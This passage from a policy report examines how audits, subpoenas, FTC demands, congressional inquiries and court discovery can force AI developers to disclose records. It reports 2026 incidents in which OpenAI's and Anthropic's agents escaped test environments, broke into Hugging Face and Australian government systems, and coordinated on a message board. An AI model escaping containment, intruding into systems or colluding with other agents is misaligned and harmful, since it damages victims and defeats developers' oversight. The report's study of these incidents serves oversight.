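If the auditor stays, the attorney general learns of the refusal from the redacted report. The developer may redact the log's contents, but it would struggle to justify redacting the fact that it withheld the log, because that fact isn't a trade secret.

The attorney general could then sue, but denying an auditor access isn't on the Act's list of punishable failures. The list does include failing to have an audit performed "as required by subsection (d)", which contains the access rule. The attorney general could therefore argue that an audit without the log didn't meet that requirement. The developer could reply that it hired a qualified auditor and received a signed report. The attorney general's reading seems stronger, but a court might hesitate to punish something the legislature left off the list.

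Even a successful suit might not produce the log. The Act provides for fines but not for a court order to comply, so the developer could pay up to $1 million and keep the log secret unless the attorney general got it as evidence during the lawsuit.

Members of the public could read that the auditor never saw the log and then complain to the attorney general or stop buying the developer's products, but they can't sue under the Act. If the state obtained the auditor's notes, the public-records exemption would cover those too.

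#### An employee who has read the log

An employee who knows what the log contains may be the state's best source. The Act protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, the emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

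The list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include the outside auditor, so an engineer who describes the log in an audit interview has less certain protection than one who calls the attorney general's hotline. Employees may care about this difference after the October dismissals at OpenAI. The Act also doesn't list retaliation as a punishable failure, so a dismissed engineer would probably have to rely on the older Illinois Whistleblower Act.

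### The federal FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would close several of these gaps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside review. The simpler one is an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up with $400 million in revenue would need this audit. The auditor could see records and systems and speak to staff. A developer that refused access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a 100-day refusal could cost $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation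 in Illinois. The U.S. attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, so a developer could no longer pass with a weak framework.

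Judging whether safeguards are adequate is much harder than judging compliance. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent assessors could disagree because they value the outcomes differently.

The assessor would have stronger ways to respond to the missing log. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, describing any material limit on its access, and could refer the refusal to the attorney general. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the developer to suspend the model. Officials could read the unredacted report and its supporting materials, and the under secretary would rule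 on disputed redactions within 30 days.

The government would also learn of more incidents under the federal bill. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside a test. Illinois uses nearly the same definition. The federal bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack.

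The bill introduced in July has no whistleblower section. A discussion draft that the sponsors released earlier did include employee protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

#### What would happen to the state laws

The July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. Congress could therefore cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three subjects.

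On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary under which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult. The federal fines are larger, but Illinois would require an audit of a developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years, while the July bill would not.

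The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At a December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national approach and warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His warning applies less to audits, because the Illinois duty covers only large developers.

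State audits also face a threat that doesn't depend on Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. Illinois could come under similar pressure well before 2028.

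### Objections to mandatory audits

#### The developer chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants next year's contract faces the same pressure to be lenient as an evaluator that wants to keep its access. Illinois forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, bars payment that depends on the result, and requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest. But the law doesn't define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether Accenture's business ties with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty, an Accenture subsidiary, from auditing Anthropic. The law also doesn't stop a developer from changing auditors each year until it finds a lenient one.

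Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the auditors, but Illinois adopted none of these measures.

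The federal bill would still let the developer choose its assessor, but only from those with a licence. The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the assessor had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend too many precautions. But the bill would weaken that incentive by making them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, including those alleging ordinary carelessness. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for auditors, but want it to be narrow and conditional on good practice.

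#### Too few auditors know the field

Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in a few specialists. That may be sensible if the specialists lead the technical work, but much less so if they only advise on it.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors subcontract or form consortia, and would accredit them at several grades, with endorsements for specialities. The federal bill allows for the shortage of auditors by delaying the verification duty until a year after a licensed assessor has room for a client. Illinois has no such exception after January 2028, so a developer that couldn't find a competent auditor would have to break the law or hire a poor one. Many contributors to the Brundage paper work for organisations that could win this business, including METR,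 Apollo Research and Transluce, so some caution is warranted about their confidence in private auditing.

#### Audits could become checklists

An auditor could confirm that every required document exists and is signed and dated, yet learn little about whether the models are safe. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and address it partly with a four-level scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

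| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly covers particular systems | Baseline for frontier AI, equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, trusts company statements less and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
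| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | Research and early trials, as it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out material deception by the company | Research first, with trials after AAL-3 |

The Illinois law doesn't specify an assurance level. An auditor with broad access to documents, and a contract that also allowed interviews and system access, might reach AAL-2. An auditor that only compared the framework with the developer's own paperwork would reach AAL-1 at best. Both reports could carry the same signed statement of compliance, but readers could tell them apart if each report had to state its level.

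Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, and they want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An annual report can't keep findings current by itself. If an auditor examined a developer in January and the developer changed its monitoring system in March, the public might wait most of a year to learn whether the new system worked.

They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Illinois instead requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. These hardly exist yet for frontier AI, so the first few auditors, chosen by the developers, will largely decide what the law requires.

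## Subpoenas, agency orders and court-ordered discovery

The Illinois auditor in the earlier example could only report that the developer had withheld its incident log. A federal agency investigating the same developer, or someone suing it, could demand the log and ask a judge to order the developer to hand it over.

### From demand to contempt

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, suspects that a developer misled customers about its safeguards. It wants all records since January that show the developer's AI agents leaving their test environments.

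The FTC starts with a civil investigative demand (CID), its form of subpoena. The CID must describe the suspected conduct and the material the agency wants. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony.

The developer's lawyers must then meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days, and most of the bargaining happens there. The lawyers might object that "every record" covers millions of automatic log entries, and offer full files on the ten worst incidents plus a list of the others. Staff have a reason to accept because they have to read whatever the developer sends. If the talks fail, the developer can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. The FTC publishes these petitions, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet may prefer to settle with the staff.

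This resembles METR's talks with OpenAI over transcripts, except that METR had no recourse if the talks failed, whereas the FTC can go to court. The FTC has to do so to enforce a CID, because a company that ignores one faces no contempt penalty until a judge has ordered it to comply.

The judge applies a test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which salt producers resisted an FTC order to report on how they were obeying an earlier ruling. The Supreme Court held that the agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence that anyone broke the law, and the Court said it could investigate out of "nothing more than official curiosity". A company can also object to the burden, but under *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) it must show that compliance would seriously hinder its normal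 business, which is hard for a developer with billions in revenue.

If the developer disobeys the judge's order, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a $350,000 penalty against Twitter for handing over records three days late under a search warrant. The fine began at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, so the total would have passed $600 million, the largest fine in the earlier worked example, on the fourteenth day.

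Contempt works against a developer that openly refuses to comply, but it does little against one that hands over most of its files and says there are no others, unless someone can show the judge that more exist.

### What a company may withhold

The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that American companies have no right against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee. American executives still have a personal right to silence, so one of them could refuse to answer questions about a break-in, but the company would then have to find somebody else to answer on its behalf. European law gives companies more protection, since *Orkem* lets them decline to give answers that amount to a confession.

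Attorney-client privilege gives stronger protection. It covers confidential conversations held to get legal advice, and *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) extended it to company lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees. But it does not cover the underlying facts, so an engineer can keep private what she told the company's lawyer about an incident but has to tell investigators what she saw if they ask.

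Companies therefore have a reason to run incident reviews through their lawyers, though this doesn't always work. After a 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One argued that the security firm Mandiant's report on the causes was protected legal work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same one even without a lawsuit.

Trade secrets can justify conditions on a company's disclosure but seldom a refusal to disclose. The FTC must keep confidential what it collects through a civil investigative demand (CID), and the public can't obtain it with a freedom-of-information request. A congressional committee can still obtain the material, but the FTC has to tell the company about the committee's request.

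Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if they act before a demand arrives. In a civil lawsuit, a judge who finds that a party deliberately destroyed electronic records can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party. Grossman and Milgrom's argument for voluntary disclosure relied on buyers making the same assumption about information a seller withholds, and here a court can tell jurors to make it. But a company that foresees no investigation or lawsuit may delete old logs on a routine schedule, and nobody can subpoena records the company never made.

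### Letters, subpoenas and the FTC's two kinds of order

Any member of Congress, including one in the minority party, can write to a company asking for information. News reports often say that Congress has "demanded" the information, but the company may lawfully ignore the letter. However, knowingly giving a false answer to a committee's investigation can be a crime.

A committee must authorise a congressional subpoena, which usually requires the majority party's agreement. If the company refuses to comply, the full chamber can vote to refer it for criminal contempt. Justice Department prosecutors then decide whether to bring the case, so a company on good terms with the administration faces less risk of prosecution. Either chamber can also authorise a civil lawsuit, which is slow.

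A subpoena threat from the majority party in Congress can be enough to get a witness to agree to testify. In November 2026, three Republican House committee chairs asked Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, to sit for an interview about chip smuggling. They gave him until the next evening to agree "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). One of the chairs said Huang had agreed to testify.

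The FTC issues a civil investigative demand (CID) when it is investigating a possible breach of the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of wrongdoing, by ordering companies to file special reports that answer its questions. The White House budget office must clear 6(b) orders to ten or more companies, so the FTC tends to pick fewer. The FTC may use what it learns from the reports in a later enforcement case.

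| Instrument | Purpose | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional letter | Any question a member wants to ask | Bad publicity |
| Congressional subpoena | Oversight or new legislation | The chamber can vote for contempt or sue |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Investigating a possible breach of the law | The FTC can seek a court order, then contempt |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Studying an industry | The same, plus a small daily penalty set by statute |
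| Discovery request in a lawsuit | Evidence for a claim or defence | The judge can order production, fine the company or decide disputed facts against it |

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

In January 2024, the FTC sent "compulsory orders" to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024). The orders, issued under section 6(b), concerned competition. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, gave the large companies too much influence.

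The commissioners voted 3–0 for the study and gave the companies 45 days to respond. According to the FTC, the orders covered the investment agreements, the reasons for them, any governance or oversight rights, and the topics of the partners' regular meetings. The companies also had to hand over what they had told other governments on these subjects, which gave staff a way to spot inconsistent answers.

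The FTC staff report, published on 17 January 2025, almost a year after the orders, made public the kinds of terms the partners had agreed to. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue, some consultation and control rights, and in some cases exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff also warned that a cloud partner could gain sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lacked.

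The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so the published study described the contracts only in general terms. The study also had little to do with safety, but it shows that five leading AI companies will give an agency private agreements and strategy papers by a deadline when they have to.

In September 2025, the FTC used section 6(b) to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. These questions were closer to an evaluator's than those in the earlier orders.

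### The inquiries after the agent incidents

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents led the FTC, Congress, several states and the Australian parliament to open inquiries, but only some of them used compulsory powers.

#### The FTC's consumer protection probe

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

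Two weeks later, the agency turned to compulsory demands, sending CIDs to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material matters because the FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised secure systems while its staff were recording agents' escapes might have deceived its customers, even if an escape does not in itself break consumer law.

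On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but a spokesperson would not name the companies. The FTC takes such testimony itself, usually in private, although CBS News had suggested that it could make the companies testify before Congress.

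Anthropic published its plans for a share sale on the same day. It warned investors that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, Curi reported. Securities law thus made Anthropic publicly disclose something about an investigation that the FTC would barely discuss. By early November, the FTC had announced no formal action and no dates for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

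FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson may already have formed a view of the evidence. In September, before the CIDs went out, he told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed the systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. That view could lead to tougher enforcement, since a company can't blame a system for following instructions. It could also make the agency less interested in why agents told to work alone began to cooperate, which is what METR and Redwood most wanted to know.

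Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the probe also covers METR. Nobody has explained whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or only wants its files. The agency has little authority over genuine nonprofits, but it can send a CID to anyone who may hold relevant evidence. METR's files could be valuable because it has written private reports on four developers and seen text that those developers redacted.

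A promise of confidentiality wouldn't let METR refuse an FTC demand for its private reports. If the FTC obtained them, developers might tell evaluators less or route sensitive answers through lawyers. A narrow demand, limited to the incidents and to facts the developers had failed to supply, would damage negotiated access less.

#### Letters and a hearing in Congress

Congress relied on requests. In August, a group of House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions and a deadline of 24 August. The letter, which the Office of Representative Greg Casar published, asked OpenAI to release the incident logs to the public. The members were in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena. According to the headline on one version of Stanciuc (2026), *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, only the Republican Speaker could put AI chief executives under oath.

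According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI supplied some of the logs on 31 August, a week late. It never released the full set. In a follow-up letter, Casar wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not public release. He also objected to the investigation's limited dates.

Senator Josh Hawley had a stronger position, as the Republican chair of a subcommittee. On 9 September, he opened an investigation with a letter of 16 questions and asked for documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson referred the press to the company's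 published report, as quoted in AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody has reported what OpenAI sent Hawley, or that he issued a subpoena.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, accepted his invitation and thanked the subcommittee for it in his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

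Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that about 1,200 of them joined the message board. He knew this because OpenAI had given METR access. The Senate's best evidence on the incident therefore came from negotiated access and had the same gaps. Senators could not use the hearing to ask OpenAI about its own decisions. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

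Hawley will soon lose control of his inquiry. Democrats take control of both chambers, and gain subpoena power, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar and his colleagues could then follow up their unanswered letters with subpoenas, if the new committee chairs agree.

#### State subpoenas

State attorneys general compelled disclosure more readily than Congress did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents more broadly, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A separate group of 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, was also seeking information about the attack. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information to California, according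 to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

New York's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. In Alabama, OpenAI had not handed over everything the state sought, according to a complaint reported on 18 September by Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*. Recipients often comply only partly while lawyers argue over scope, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was defying the subpoena.

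#### The Australian parliamentary inquiry

Australia's parliament got more from an invitation than the Senate did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites, a joint committee on AI held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). None of the reports mentions a summons. Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses, but a summons has little force against someone who stays outside Australia.

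Kwon's evidence and the surrounding disclosures gave the public a usable timeline. On 18 June, an agent reached non-public statistics on the Medicare health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email.

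By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. A court would have to give serious weight to a cost like that when assessing the burden of a broad subpoena. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same committee that his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar Australian breach, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee had no practical way to check either company's search.

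| Inquiry | Compulsory process? | What it produced publicly |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Yes, demands for documents and testimony | No findings by early November |
| House Democrats | No, letters | Complaints about a late and partial reply |
| Senator Hawley | None reported | Testimony from outside experts |
| California attorney general | Yes, a subpoena | A promise from OpenAI to provide information |
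| Australian parliament | None reported | A timeline, an apology and the scale of OpenAI's search |

So far, the public has learned the most from the voluntary appearances. That may change, because agencies work in private and can take years to publish. Kwon also had a particular reason to be open in Sydney, since OpenAI was trying to repair its standing with a government considering new rules.

### Outside experts in the New York copyright cases

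Independent experts have come closest to examining a developer's records against its will in copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and in April 2025 a judicial panel combined many of them in New York under Judge Sidney Stein. In a civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to produce relevant evidence, a process called discovery, and can hire experts to study that evidence.

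#### Inspecting the training data

OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts search its training data under tight restrictions. In a related California case, the experts had to work in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, and leave their phones and cameras outside. In the Times case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software.

By 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search in under three weeks. They then told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their saved work on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folders and file names, so they had to redo about a week's work. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing it deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the plaintiffs had requested. Even with a court's backing, the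 experts depended on OpenAI to keep their workspace running, much as METR and Redwood did in San Francisco.

A protective order, in which a judge limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it, covers this kind of material. Such orders typically give the company advance notice of each expert so that it can object. The experts must agree in writing to use the material only for the lawsuit and to return or destroy it afterward. An expert who found detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus in the training data could not publish this or warn a safety evaluator such as METR without the company's consent or a change to the order.

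#### The 20 million conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted records of ChatGPT's responses to users, to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting these logs. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' choice to erase their conversations. The duty to keep new logs ended in September.

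The two sides then argued about the size of the sample. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, chosen at random from two years of use, and estimated that removing names and other identifying details would take about 12 weeks. In October, OpenAI proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' work.

On 7 November 2025, Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations. On 2 December she refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. Stein accepted that conversations without copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive method, and that the smaller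 sample, the de-identification and the protective order protected users' privacy well enough.

Statistically, the newspapers were right to insist on the whole sample. Even on OpenAI's figure of 0.01%, 2,000 of the 20 million conversations would be relevant. A complete random sample also lets an expert estimate how common copying is. If the experts found no copied article in the 20 million conversations, they could say with 95% confidence that copying happened in fewer than about one conversation in 6.7 million over that period. They couldn't conclude this from conversations OpenAI had picked with its own search terms. METR and Redwood faced the same problem with their first transcripts and needed another visit to reduce it, whereas the newspapers could ask a judge to order the full sample.

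The order was only partly against OpenAI's will. OpenAI had proposed the figure of 20 million conversations itself, but the court forced it to give up control over which of them the experts would see.

#### Time, cost and the need for a legal claim

The log order became final at the district court two years after the Times sued. By then, OpenAI had replaced many of the models that produced the conversations, which dated from December 2022 to November 2024. Old logs do no harm in a copyright case, which concerns past copying, but a safety evaluator would have learned about a model's risks too late to affect its release.

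The Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024 alone. Few evaluators could afford that. They also can't sue just because a model worries them, since a plaintiff needs a recognised legal claim. One group is testing the limits of that requirement. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack, seeking an injunction instead of money, as Liu reported. If the case survives OpenAI's objections, the group could seek discovery of the incident logs. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

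### What compulsion can and can't reach

Subpoenas work best when investigators know roughly which document they want. A demand for staff messages about one suspicious network alert on 27 June would be easy to enforce, and the messages would answer a question about OpenAI's conduct that METR and Redwood had no authority to ask. A broad demand for everything about safety tends to lead to months of negotiation and may produce so many messages that investigators miss the important one. Evaluators with negotiated access can help by telling officials which records exist.

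Sworn testimony can also reveal information that nobody would volunteer. In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about a 52-page memo criticising Altman. Sutskever had sent the memo to independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. The transcript became public soon afterwards. Apollo, by contrast, could not freely publish such an account under its agreement with OpenAI.

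Experiments are much harder to compel. Federal discovery rules let a party test or sample relevant items, so a judge could in principle order a developer to run a model for the other side's experts. But good evaluators adjust their tests as results come in. An evaluator who sees a model behave oddly will want to try new prompts that afternoon, with more computing power or a different version of the model. If the developer objected to each request, the judge would have to rule on experimental design, and the developer might retire the model before the testing was finished.

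A demand for documents also covers only records up to a certain date, so investigators have to issue another for later records. A settlement can provide longer-lasting access. When Facebook settled an FTC privacy case for $5 billion in 2019, it also accepted a 20-year order with regular assessments by an independent assessor whom the FTC had to approve. An AI developer that settled the present probe might have to accept similar assessments of its safeguards. However, the FTC would first need a strong enough case to make the developer settle, and the assessor would report mainly to the agency.

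Evidence often becomes public when lawyers use it at trial or attach it to an important motion, although judges can seal trade secrets. If the parties settle early or the agency drops its investigation, most of the documents stay private. Experts who read them must keep the contents confidential, even if they found serious risks.

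## Researchers' access to social media data before and after it became a legal duty

For years, academics who study social media asked companies for data without a statute or lawsuit to compel disclosure. They depended on voluntary initiatives by the platforms, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, then gave them a legal route to some of the same data, so these researchers have now tried both negotiated and compelled access.

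### Social Science One

In April 2018, Facebook promised to support independent research on social media and elections. A month earlier, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data* (2019), Facebook's partner was Social Science One, which Harvard and Stanford academics set up to arrange the data sharing.

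The founders, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, wanted to avoid a common deadlock, in which a company insists on approving what researchers publish and the researchers refuse. Under their plan, a small commission of academics would sign non-disclosure agreements, examine Facebook's internal information, choose the data worth releasing and give up any right to publish from it. Other researchers would then apply for the data and publish without Facebook's approval. Foundations paid for the grants through the Social Science Research Council (SSRC).

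This protected publication well, but Facebook still controlled when the data arrived and what it contained. The first dataset was to cover web links shared on Facebook, with counts of the kinds of users who saw and clicked them. King and Persily expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty, largely because of worries about privacy law and about outsiders identifying individual users. The eventual solution was differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data.

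In August 2019, the funders complained that the 83 selected scholars had received "only a portion" of what they had been led to expect, and gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest (The Express Tribune, *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit*). In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) said the SSRC would pause all reviews of new proposals but pay existing researchers their full grants whatever happened.

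Facebook missed the deadline, and the funders left. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, blamed technical and legal complexities and said the original project would wind down by the end of the year. In December, Social Science One's European advisers called the reduced dataset that scholars had received "extremely limited in scientific value". The ultimatum had little force because the funders could withdraw only their own money, which went to the researchers, so Facebook lost some goodwill but faced no penalty.

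Facebook kept working on the data after the project's funders left. In a joint statement with Social Science One, it had promised continued access for current and future grant recipients, and in February 2020 it released a dataset covering about 38 million links. Some researchers had built their plans around this data, which arrived more than a year late.

#### The missing half of American users

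In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the dataset had left out about half of its American users. Facebook had told researchers that the dataset covered everyone, but it included only people who had engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their political leaning. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

The omission could seriously distort a study. Suppose that 10% of politically engaged users click on a false story in a given month, compared with 2% of everyone else, and that each group makes up half the population. The true rate is 6%, but researchers using the faulty data would report 10%.

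Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts, and the totals didn't match. He could check the dataset this way only because Facebook had published that second set of figures, and researchers had been using the dataset for a year and a half by the time he found the problem. METR and Redwood used a similar check in the Hugging Face investigation, when they compared OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' message board.

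Kubzansky and Drinkwater of the Omidyar Network, another funder, concluded that future projects should try to get the same results without relying on a private company's "goodwill and commitment".

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's next large collaboration, on the 2020 American election, still relied on goodwill. King and Persily recommended the academics Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead it, and the two recruited mostly from Social Science One's members, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

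This project let researchers run experiments, which an archive of old posts doesn't allow. For three months around the election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed what consenting users saw. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order while others kept the usual algorithm. The chronological feed cut the time people spent on the platforms but didn't measurably change how polarised they were.

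The 17 outside academics helped design the studies but couldn't work on the raw user data. Meta employees analyzed that data, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains. To guard against interference, the team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, watched the work throughout and was free to comment on it publicly.

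Wagner published his assessment in *Science* in July 2023, alongside the first results. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta" and that the project should not be a model for others, as Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* recounts. One of his concerns was that the academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. They were free to analyse any question they thought of, but they might not know which questions the company's records could answer.

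Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers on the Facebook election project had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that it had not paid them. Times Higher Education reported in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) that the academics thought the project showed the huge value of access to social media data, but that people involved also warned against using it as a model for future collaborations.

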